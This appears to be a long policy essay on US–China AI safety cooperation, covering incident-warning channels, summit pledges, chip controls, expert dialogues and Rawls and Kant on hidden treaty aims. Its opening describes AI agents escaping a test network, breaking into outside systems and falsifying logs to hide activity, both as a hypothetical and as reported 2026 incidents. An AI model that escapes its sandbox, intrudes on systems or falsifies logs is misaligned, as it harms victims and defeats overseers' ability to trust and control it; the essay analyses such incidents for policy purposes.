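Suppose an American company is training an AI agent to find security flaws in a test network that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. On Monday night the agent finds a way out, enters the appointment system of a hospital group in Guangzhou and copies some passwords. The company's engineers notice the traffic on Tuesday morning and shut the agent down. Something similar happened in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

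The company first has to tell an American office. If the law gives it two weeks to do so, the Chinese hospital will probably find the intrusion before the company reports it, and the hospital's investigators will see only that someone in the United States has stolen its passwords.

If the company reports at once, American staff check the incident against the threshold. They send a warning under Triolo's standard, because the agent entered a system without permission, but they might not under Chan's, because the hospital is still working. A threshold based on harm alone would delay many warnings until they were no longer useful. One based on access would produce more warnings and more embarrassment for the companies.

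The American message gives the times of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used, the systems it entered and whether it has stopped. It leaves out the model's internal parameters and how the agent escaped. Chinese engineers can compare the details in the message with the hospital's own records, which helps them remove the intruder and check part of the American account. The American staff should admit what they don't know, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

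In China, the officer on duty needs permission in advance to acknowledge the message and pass it to the hospital. Chinese military officers have often lacked this authority during crises. Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly if the agent reaches a nuclear command system instead of a hospital.

The warning is most valuable for what it tells Beijing about American intentions. Suppose Chinese officials who trace the intrusion to the United States first think there is a 60 percent chance that it was deliberate. They believe Washington would send a prompt warning in 80 percent of real accidents, and would send a false one as cover in 10 percent of attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate becomes

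(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 16 percent

The table gives the result with and without a warning, and for a weaker system in which only 20 percent of accidents lead to a warning.

| Chance that the intrusion was deliberate | Warnings follow 80% of accidents | Warnings follow 20% of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A warning arrives | 16% | 43% |
| No warning arrives | 87% | 63% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. When reporting is reliable, Chinese officials are reassured if they receive a warning about an American accident and alarmed if they don't. If an American company hides an accident, they will be more suspicious than they would have been without the channel. When reporting is weak, they learn little from the channel, whether or not a warning comes. This is a good reason to write the domestic reporting rules before relying on the channel.

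### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent set out what he wanted from the next meeting, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, and to set up direct alerts about serious incidents. But he said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

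Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that selects its own target would violate the first version of the agreement but perhaps not the second.

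The Chinese government has not clearly confirmed either. In Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but did not mention military operations. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* found that the foreign ministry's statement also did not mention military limits. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

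Xi's general phrase is compatible with Bessent's account, which Beijing does not appear to have denied. But in the same city on the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration on reducing nuclear risks, so the leaders could put sensitive subjects in writing that week when they wanted to. One possible reason for China's caution is that its military, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. For now the pledge is known only from one party's account of a conversation, which makes it weaker evidence of agreement than the Lima statement.

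Trump added to the confusion on 20 November by announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. Days earlier, he had told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. He may see no contradiction if the guardrails apply only to the United States and China.

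It is also unclear whether Bessent and He held the session they had promised for November. Reports of the summit describe the leaders' conversation about AI but mention neither a separate meeting of the dialogue nor a working incident channel. On the day of the summit, the Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* that officials still had to settle the channel's details. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs will probably take up much of their time.

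### Chips in exchange for safety

China has wanted relief from chip controls since the Geneva talks, and the United States wants commitments on safety. In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would ease its export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer thinks the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024.

The main argument for a deal is that China has asked for chips. Chen predicted toothless clauses because he believed Washington would offer nothing Beijing cared about. American leverage may also shrink with time. Trump has acknowledged that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Someone who accepts this might prefer to trade the controls for something useful now. Easing them would also weaken the suspicion Sullivan described, that American safety proposals are a trap.

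But according to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips that the United States will license for sale to them. If so, Washington would have to offer better chips to get much in return, and Chinese developers could use them to build the more dangerous models that Washington fears. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that attackers already use.

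The exchange is also hard to balance, because a chip works for years after delivery, whereas a company could stop testing its models properly within a month and foreigners might not notice. Delivering the chips in stages would reduce this problem but not solve it. Former officials such as Remler also worry that China will claim to be weak to get better terms. Many in Washington now think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and in the Obama administration's talks on cybersecurity.

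A more basic objection is that if the United States offers concessions in return for safety measures, Beijing may hold back measures it would have taken anyway until it gets a concession for them. Shanghai AI Lab tested models for extreme risks without an American concession, and a Chinese hospital benefits from a warning whatever happens to chip sales.

This objection is strongest for warnings and basic tests, which serve both countries, and weaker for commitments that would require China to give something up, such as a limit on training its most powerful models. Beijing could fairly ask for something in return, which might include chips if both sides could check compliance. The incident channel should therefore stay separate from chip sales, but it would be premature to rule out exchanging chips for commitments in every future agreement.

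### Wider cooperation and tighter controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad without buying the hardware. Chen had predicted more open containment after the midterms, and the timing fits that prediction, although there were other causes. Spying allegations surrounding Nvidia's former chief executive, which China calls groundless, had intensified a dispute inside the administration over selling chips to China.

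China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over new chip controls, but Xi received Trump with unusual warmth. Beijing had suspended military and climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, yet the chip controls did not stop the AI talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, calls Trump "Xi's best option" because China needs his help to prevent further controls. If she is right, the AI talks survived partly because they give Beijing a way to argue against further controls. Rivalry has not yet captured the talks, but Chinese restraint may last only as long as it seems to be working.

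Cooperation seems to be widening, from nuclear weapons in Lima to an incident channel in Washington, and then perhaps to major military operations. If so, this is what Schmitter called spill-around, since no joint body has gained any authority. The dialogue had lapsed, and officials revived it because Mythos frightened them, so the widening did not grow out of Lima in the way Haas would have expected. Lima did provide a model, however, as people in the AI industry advised the Trump administration to seek targeted deals like the one on nuclear weapons instead of a single sweeping agreement.

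Experts disagree about how much further the talks can go. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes each side reluctant to accept limits. He still thinks talking can help both governments understand the risks. Sisson is slightly more hopeful that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would have the two countries start by discussing how each sees the dangers and what it can do about them within its own system.

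None of this has brought the two governments' political values closer, and neither government claims that it will. Bessent said in his November speech that the two countries' approaches "will not always converge", and Wang's definition of respect rules out convergence.

The talks also depend heavily on two men and on trade. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", and he has about two years left in office. Bessent and He can speak for their leaders, which is an advantage over the diplomats who met in Geneva. But they also negotiate tariffs and mineral exports, and the current trade truce runs out in January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could end too. The naval agreement of 1972 had its own officers and annual meeting, and the incident channel would be safer if it had similar arrangements before January.

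## AI safety cooperation among scientists and at the United Nations

American and Chinese experts kept meeting after the official AI dialogue lapsed in 2025. In Peter Haas's theory, experts who agree on the causes of a problem can persuade their governments to share their view. AI is a fair test of the theory because the experts have met for seven years and one of their ideas has appeared in a statement by two presidents.

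### The unofficial talks

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing began a track-two dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. According to the South China Morning Post, its first leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private foundations pay for the meetings, which take place in neutral countries.

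Brookings (2025) counted 11 rounds of the experts' dialogue by January 2025. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from CISS, count 14 by June 2026. So the experts met three times while the governments' own dialogue was mostly dormant. Much of their work is basic. For example, each side has written a glossary to show the other what it means by AI terms.

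The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together more computer scientists than security experts. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started them with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings, from October 2023 to 2026. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, such as systems copying or improving themselves without human approval.

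That September in Venice, they discussed enforcement. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines. An international body could later set standards for verification, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. These proposals go well beyond anything the US or Chinese government has accepted.

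### Bletchley and Singapore

Governments gave these scientists a more official role in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of misuse and loss of control. The summit led to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, took part in the interim edition of May 2024. The report makes no policy recommendations, so rivals can take part more easily.

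In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Contributors spoke for themselves, so their agreement does not bind their employers or governments.

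The group met again in May 2026, this time with participants from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) moved research on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse from the control category into its own main area. They also set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs. Contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

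This is widening, though only among experts and into neighbouring technical subjects. It may also matter less than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues concede that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Developers often lack an incentive to use those methods, and scientists cannot create one by agreeing on a research agenda.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

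The strongest candidate for a case of expert influence is the Lima statement of November 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had discussed the idea for years. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits those discussions with laying the groundwork for the statement, though Brookings convened them and so has a stake in the claim. A commentary in China-US Focus describes unofficial "track-two" talks as an important foundation for the government dialogue.

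The idea had other official sources. In October 2022 the Biden administration's nuclear policy review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for critical steps in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. By then experts no longer needed to persuade the US government, so the open question is why China agreed.

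The experts may have helped by settling on terms that worked in both languages, or by assuring Chinese officials that the principle would still let them use AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces. Or Xi may have agreed only because the statement required little of him. A memo from a Chinese participant to the foreign ministry, or a Chinese negotiator's account, could help decide between these explanations. Historians of Pugwash have at least one such internal Soviet assessment, but no similar document from the AI talks seems to be public. So far, there is good evidence that the experts discussed the idea before the leaders adopted it, but weak evidence that their discussions led China to accept it.

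According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), many observers took the Lima statement as a sign that the dialogue would extend to wider strategic subjects, but the talks lapsed shortly afterward.

Sun Chenghao of CISS now suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle and extending it to other powerful strategic weapons. Britain and France have already made their own commitments, so Russia would be the main addition. The agreement on military AI that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit somewhat resembles Sun's second suggestion, but no public evidence connects them.

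Experts may have more influence over details. In the CISS collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a short template for messages about AI incidents that affect the military. Each message would include the time, the sector affected, the sender's confidence about who was responsible, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem. Qi published this three months before the two governments agreed to create an incident channel. American officials were already discussing one, so he did not give them the idea, but they could still use his template.

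### Research that rivals can share

Scientists who agree that AI is dangerous still have to decide what they can safely study together. An expert who shows a rival how to test a model for knowledge of biological weapons may also show the rival how to extract more of that knowledge.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues identify four risks of cooperation in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks, or let a hostile partner sabotage shared tools. The table summarizes how they think these risks apply to four kinds of work.

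| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Often avoidable | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security | A hidden flaw could let a cheater appear to comply |
| Protocols and best practices | Little risk | Minimal | Avoidable if the subject is chosen well | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards to their interests |
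| Shared infrastructure | Possible, but probably a small effect | Hard to gain unnoticed | Depends on links to national systems | Considerable |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible through methods for drawing out a model's best performance | High for cyberweapons, low for bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim someone has made. If two countries promised to announce any training run above a certain size, for instance, a device might confirm how much computing power a data centre had used without revealing anything about the model. Partners could reduce the risk of sabotage by designing the device in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

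Evaluations are harder because testers try to find out the most a model can do, and the methods they discover can also be used to improve models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and developers then built the instruction into some products.

This ranking covers the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. Bucknall and colleagues also acknowledge that methods for verifying the use of computing power are at an early stage, so a subject on which rivals can safely cooperate may not yet produce much they can use.

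The ranking also leaves out political disagreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could test whether models produce false or biased content, since this reveals few military secrets. But American and Chinese testers may disagree about which answers are false, especially on questions about the Communist Party. They could easily agree that a model should not help terrorists build a biological weapon, though a good test of this would involve dangerous knowledge.

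Later work has mostly built on this argument. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus cite Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of "areas of mutual interest", and compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which are rivals but share safety information. Their discussion of evaluations is more optimistic. Song and colleagues think a country would want to warn others if it discovered that a new system could help criminals, although its methods for drawing out dangerous abilities might be too sensitive to share. Bengio and the researcher Sören Mindermann helped write all three documents, so the documents do not independently confirm one another.

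*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents to find where American and Chinese concerns overlap. The comparison identifies subjects for discussion, but not which research is safe to share.

American officials have become more worried about access to models. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to train their own models on the answers of American ones. Any joint test that gave Chinese researchers extensive access to an American model would raise the same concern, but work on protocols would not, because it requires no access.

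### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The panel will publish a yearly review of research on AI's risks and benefits. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and would serve in a personal capacity. The members include Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

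The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. China and Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, according to Newsday. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a core issue.

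The Global Dialogue met in the summer of 2026. Brookings reports that organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasized adoption and economic growth. Including more countries thus widened the agenda but made safety less central, because many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

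### Russia

Russia plays little part in the channels that connect American and Chinese scientists. It did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, and neither edition of the Singapore Consensus lists a Russian institution among its contributors. Russia participates mostly through the UN and organizations that China leads, including the new World AI Cooperation Organization. An AI safety report from the World Internet Conference, another Chinese-led body, names an expert from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, which belongs to the Russian foreign ministry.

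Russia also has a nominee on the UN panel. Ukraine objected that the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest.

Russia has been more resistant on weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending launch orders if an attack kills the country's leaders. By most accounts a small crew would still make the final decision, but Russia has kept the details secret. A promise of human control would therefore be especially useful from Russia, but it has the weakest ties of any nuclear power to the scientists who promote such a promise.

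### Hazards and political rights

China has accepted some language about rights in AI agreements. The Bletchley Declaration lists human rights and privacy among the subjects that governments need to address. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on trustworthy AI, which affirms that people have the same rights online as offline. But unlike the Helsinki Final Act, these texts do not define the rights in detail or set up meetings where other states can raise violations. China has kept its ban on AI content that challenges the socialist system.

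The experts mostly discuss hazards. Edelman, an American participant in the track-two talks, told Brookings that "mutual anxiety" about national security seemed to unite the United States and China. The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research. It calls disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but recommends studying accepted ways to manage it, such as voting. Chinese contributors could support this recommendation because it concerned how models behave, not how governments are chosen.

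Disinformation is harder to separate from politics, because someone has to decide what is false. Dong Ting of CISS says the agenda of US–China AI talks has expanded in the past two years, but disinformation "has barely entered the conversation". She proposes time for governments to consult before reacting to a suspicious video, compatible labels showing where content came from, and more official records online for chatbots to use.

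The consultation period would be useful whatever either government thinks about censorship. The other proposals carry some risk of reverse spillover. Labels that trace a video to its source might help police find a dissident who made it, and a larger supply of official Chinese records could bring Beijing's version of history into chatbots' answers abroad.

### How independent the Chinese experts are

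Chinese participants in these talks are often close to the state. CISS does research for several ministries, including the foreign ministry, and most of the criticism in its 2026 collection is directed at Washington. In 2024 Xi sent Andrew Yao a letter praising his work. The American delegation also includes former officials, such as Colin Kahl, who worked at the Pentagon, but they can criticize their government in public at much less risk.

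Chinese scientists have shown some independence on AI hazards. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a 2023 call by participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Beijing has not imposed such a requirement or agreed to the Venice statement's proposal to make market access depend on international safety standards. The dialogues have produced no comparable challenge to Chinese censorship.

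Closeness to the state can also help an expert influence policy, since officials are more likely to read a scholar whom their ministry pays for advice. The Chinese experts do not expect their advice to transform relations. One CISS researcher, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and recommends cooperation on narrow subjects where both countries clearly share a risk.

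The scientists' independence would be tested more severely if Beijing publicly rejected a safety measure they had already endorsed, such as international verification, and they had to decide whether to keep defending it.

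## Is it honest to hope that a safety pact will change the other side's values?

American officials could sign a narrow AI agreement with China while hoping it will help make China freer. That hope can raise a moral problem even if it is unrealistic. If Beijing signs a pact to prevent accidents, and Washington also means it to loosen the Communist Party's hold on power, the two governments may not have agreed to the same thing. But "hope" can refer to several attitudes, not all of them dishonest.

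### Four versions of the hope

Suppose the United States and China promise to warn each other within a day whenever an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other. Their agreement lists what each warning must contain and names the offices that will send and receive it.

An American negotiator might privately hope that Chinese officials who get used to reporting accidents frankly will come to value frankness in government generally. She would negotiate the same text, and run the pact the same way, even if she knew China's politics would never change. She deceives nobody, because Beijing gets exactly the warnings the text promises. People routinely sign contracts without listing everything they hope will come of them.

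The president might disclose his hope by saying in a speech that he expects cooperation to make China more open. The speech may be unwise, given Beijing's fear of "peaceful evolution", but Chinese leaders can take it into account before they sign. If the president doesn't believe what he says and only wants votes in Congress, he deceives Americans, not the Chinese. Clinton's critics have suspected him of something like this over trade with China.

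An undisclosed aim changes what officials do. The White House might, for example, tell its staff to use the pact's meetings to find reform-minded Chinese officials and help their careers, while assuring Beijing that the meetings are only about accidents. This would deceive the Chinese government about an activity it would almost certainly have refused to allow. It would also deceive the Chinese engineers who attend. They could go to prison if the police discovered what the meetings were for, and they would have had no chance to decide whether to take that risk.

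Finally, Washington might add a design feature only to change its partner's values. It could ask that Chinese engineers spend a month each year in American laboratories and claim that this will help them understand incident reports, although its own experts think written reports would work just as well. Beijing would be giving up its engineers' time for a safety benefit that Washington knows doesn't exist. This is the clearest violation of consent, because Washington would be lying about one of the pact's own terms. If the visits did help engineers diagnose accidents, and Washington would want them for that reason alone, it could also hope they changed the engineers' values without being dishonest. Washington could also admit the political purpose and bargain for the visits openly, as West European governments did with the rights provisions at Helsinki.

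Chinese officials can still be deceived about this even if Beijing already assumes the worst. With only a general suspicion, they don't know which meetings or clauses have a hidden purpose, so they can't give informed consent to any particular one.

### What Rawls meant by a modus vivendi

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) used a treaty between rival states to explain a modus vivendi, an agreement each party keeps because it serves its own interests. Careful negotiators write the treaty so that both states know neither would gain by breaking it. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if circumstances change.

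In an overlapping consensus, the parties agree on principles that each endorses for its own moral reasons. A religious believer may support freedom of conscience because she thinks faith has to be free, and a secular liberal may support it because he values autonomy. Rawls's test is whether they would still support the principle if one of them became much more powerful. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants who tolerated each other would have failed this test, because each side thought a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy and would have done so once it was strong enough.

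An incident pact would almost certainly start as a modus vivendi. Suppose the United States gained such a lead in AI that it no longer needed Chinese warnings. It would stop sending its own if it had sent them only to get China's in return, but it would continue if it thought it owed foreigners a warning about dangers it had created.

### How a modus vivendi might deepen

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could become an overlapping consensus, and his example was religious toleration. People reluctantly accept liberal principles as the only alternative to more civil war. Most of them have never worked out how their religion or philosophy bears on politics, so they can come to value the new institutions without first giving up their beliefs. The institutions take the most dangerous question, whose faith the state will enforce, off the political agenda. People begin to trust one another as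 they see others deliberately doing their part. If they later notice a conflict between their doctrine and the institutions, they may revise the doctrine. Rawls suggests, for example, that it is hard to believe in the damnation of people one has long cooperated with on fair terms.

Rawls expanded this account in Lecture IV of *Political Liberalism* (1993) by adding an intermediate stage, a "constitutional consensus", in which citizens accept elections and some basic rights but do not yet share deeper ideas about justice. Political competition then deepens the agreement, because a party that wants a majority has to persuade people outside its own faith and so learns to argue in terms they can accept.

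Rawls's argument is probably the most respectable philosophical basis for hoping that a limited bargain will change values, but very little of it applies to an AI pact. His citizens begin by accepting liberal principles, if only grudgingly, and then live under them for generations. An incident pact contains no liberal principles about how to govern, and most Chinese citizens would never notice it. The two countries also share no elections in which parties must win over each other's supporters.

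The commitment to warn could deepen. Chinese and American officials might come to see hiding a dangerous accident as wrong as well as imprudent, each for their own reasons. That would be an overlapping consensus, though only about accidents. Governments of very different kinds joined a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, so such a rule does not require similar politics.

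### Rawls's limits on pressing liberal values

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that liberal societies owe full respect to some nonliberal societies, which he called "decent." Williams explains in *Beyond Democracy Promotion* (2021) that a decent society is peaceful and protects a basic set of human rights. Its law serves an idea of the common good that includes everyone's interests. It need not hold competitive elections, but it must consult its people, take dissent seriously, allow freedom of conscience and let people emigrate.

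Rawls did not want liberal governments to press decent non-liberal societies to change, or even to offer them incentives. He wanted governments to encourage change only by setting an example. Yet he openly hoped that these societies would change, and he thought that one that received respect might be "more likely, over time, to recognize the advantages of liberal institutions".

The philosopher Samuel Freeman, in a chapter also titled *The Law of Peoples*, stresses that Rawls never thought illiberal societies had no duty to reform. He adds that relations between societies normally rest on treaties and go no further than the treaties' terms. On that view, a government that secretly uses a treaty for a purpose its terms don't cover is taking more than its partner agreed to give.

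Rawls's restraint probably does not protect China. It jails peaceful critics and has interned Uyghurs on a large scale, so it does not seem to meet his conditions for decency. Two of his other categories might fit. "Benevolent absolutisms" respect most human rights but give their people no say in government. "Outlaw states" are aggressive or, on some readings, gravely abuse their own citizens, and liberal governments may pressure them, including through sanctions. Even if China belongs in one of these categories, Rawls's practical warning still applies. Contempt from liberal societies tends to cause resentment, which makes reform less likely.

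Others think Rawls was too strict with liberal governments. Blain Neufeld, in *Liberal Foreign Policy and the Ideal of Fair Social Cooperation*, argues that decent hierarchical societies are not fair to their own members, so economic incentives to liberalize can be justified. He wants foreign policy to aim ultimately at a world where every society respects liberal democratic rights. But his argument does not support a hidden aim, because the other government can decline an incentive that is offered publicly.

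### Peace without shared values

The British philosopher John Gray thought that even Rawls expected too much agreement. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argued that liberals have understood toleration both as a route to eventual agreement on the best way to live and as a means of peace among people who will never agree. He wanted liberals to give up the first idea. He reasoned that nearly every way of life has interests that peace protects, so people can settle on terms of coexistence without hoping that their values will converge. Times Higher Education's *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism* quotes and questions his view that living together in peace requires common institutions but not common values.

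Both governments can value truthful warnings for selfish reasons, which is all Gray's argument requires. An incident pact does seem to need at least that one common value, because warnings are worthless if neither side cares whether they are true.

Ferrara (2018) makes a more serious objection in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*. If peace matters more than justice, any settlement that stops the fighting seems acceptable, however cruel. Gray avoided this conclusion by saying that universal human values limit what a modus vivendi may contain. Ferrara replies that people accept these limits because the limits are right, not because they are useful, so Gray has brought back the moral principles he hoped to do without. David McCabe, who is more sympathetic to Gray's approach, concedes in *Modus Vivendi as a Global Political Morality* that a worldwide modus vivendi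 needs some minimum standard of decent treatment.

Ferrara also argues that Gray's kind of agreement is stable only when the parties have roughly equal power and similar stakes. This is a worry for AI because one country could pull far ahead. *Instability and modus vivendi* (2021) accepts that such arrangements are unstable but denies that they entrench injustice more than liberal theories do, partly because the parties remain free to demand something better.

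Ferrara's criticisms weaken Gray's theory as a complete account of politics, but they do much less to weaken the claim that a modus vivendi is enough for one narrow agreement. American and Soviet naval officers followed their rules at sea for decades without believing in each other's systems. The two sides in an agreement like this are also unusually honest, since neither pretends to have a better motive than self-interest.

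### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant dealt with hidden aims in treaties in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). His first article holds that a peace settlement is invalid if it secretly reserves issues for a future war. In an appendix he offered a more general test of the principle someone acts on, or "maxim". A policy that affects other people's rights is unjust if the policymaker could not announce the maxim behind it without provoking everyone's opposition and defeating the policy.

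Kant's example is a state that makes promises but intends to break them if its survival is at stake. If the state announced this maxim, others would avoid allying with it or unite against it, so the maxim works only while it stays secret. Similarly, if Washington announced, "We will use accident meetings to build a political opposition in China, and tell Beijing that we are not doing so," Beijing would cancel the meetings. A promise to send accident warnings is different, because a warning system works only if both sides know about it.

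Kant acknowledged that passing the test doesn't prove a policy is just, because a state with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

The test also rejects some harmless secrets. A negotiator can't reveal the lowest offer she would accept without losing her bargaining position, and someone planning a surprise party can't tell the guest of honour. One remedy is to apply the test to the general practice instead of the particular act. Governments can say publicly that negotiators keep their lowest offers secret without disrupting negotiations, but saying that they attach hidden political programmes to safety agreements would make every partner suspicious of the next agreement.

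A private hope can fail the test for an innocent reason. Chinese officials might learn frankness from working with Americans, but become defensive if told that the Americans hoped for this. Secrecy then protects the effect, as it does with a surprise party, without depriving Beijing of anything it bargained for.

A harder problem is that the objections may come only from the regime. A plan to smuggle dissidents out of a dictatorship would also fail if its organizers announced it, but the opposition would come from the police, not from everyone. The Party's anger at a plan to weaken it therefore doesn't prove that the plan wrongs the Chinese people. The test works better as protection for those who have to rely on an agreement than as a general ban on keeping secrets from dictators.

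### Integration by stealth

The dispute over hidden aims has already arisen in Europe. In *Dilemmas of European Integration* (2005), the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone criticized what he called "integration by stealth". He argued that European leaders who wanted political union pursued it through economic measures because they doubted that voters would accept it if asked directly. This left voters little chance to debate political union. In his view, it also produced worse policies, because officials could value a measure for advancing integration even if it did little to solve its stated problem.

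Defenders reply that the aim was public from the start. Schuman's declaration of 1950 described the coal and steel plan as a first step towards a European federation, and the Treaty of Rome included the phrase "ever closer union". Elected parliaments ratified the treaties, and some countries also held referendums. In 1992 French voters narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. Danish voters rejected it that year and approved it in 1993, after their government obtained exemptions.

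This is a good answer to the charge that leaders hid their goal. It is a weaker defense of their methods, because a voter who approves a treaty has not approved every later use of it. After French and Dutch voters rejected the European constitution in 2005, governments put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which both countries' parliaments ratified without another referendum.

Majone's complaint about bad policy may matter even more for an AI pact than his complaint about stealth. Officials who want a pact to change China will tend to favour large meetings and long visits, even when a quick message between two duty officers would do more to contain an accident.

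### The case for hoping

Treaties are agreements between governments, and the Chinese government does not let its citizens choose who speaks for them. A Chinese journalist in prison has never agreed that foreigners should respect her jailers' political system. If Americans believe that she has a right to speak, they can hardly be indifferent to whether she is allowed to. If they gave up hoping that a pact would change the Party's values in order to please the Party, they would be siding with the Party against her.

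Not every attempt to influence people is manipulation. Manipulation gets around someone's judgment, for instance by exploiting a false belief, while an open example leaves people free to judge. Suppose an American company publishes an embarrassing report about its own accident, journalists criticize the company, and nobody goes to prison. Chinese engineers who read the report can decide for themselves whether they would like their own country to work that way. If the company hides the accident instead, the engineers may reasonably draw the opposite lesson.

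This is a strong argument for keeping the hope and stating it when asked, but it does not justify deceiving the engineers, who are among the citizens the hoped-for change is supposed to benefit.

### The case against

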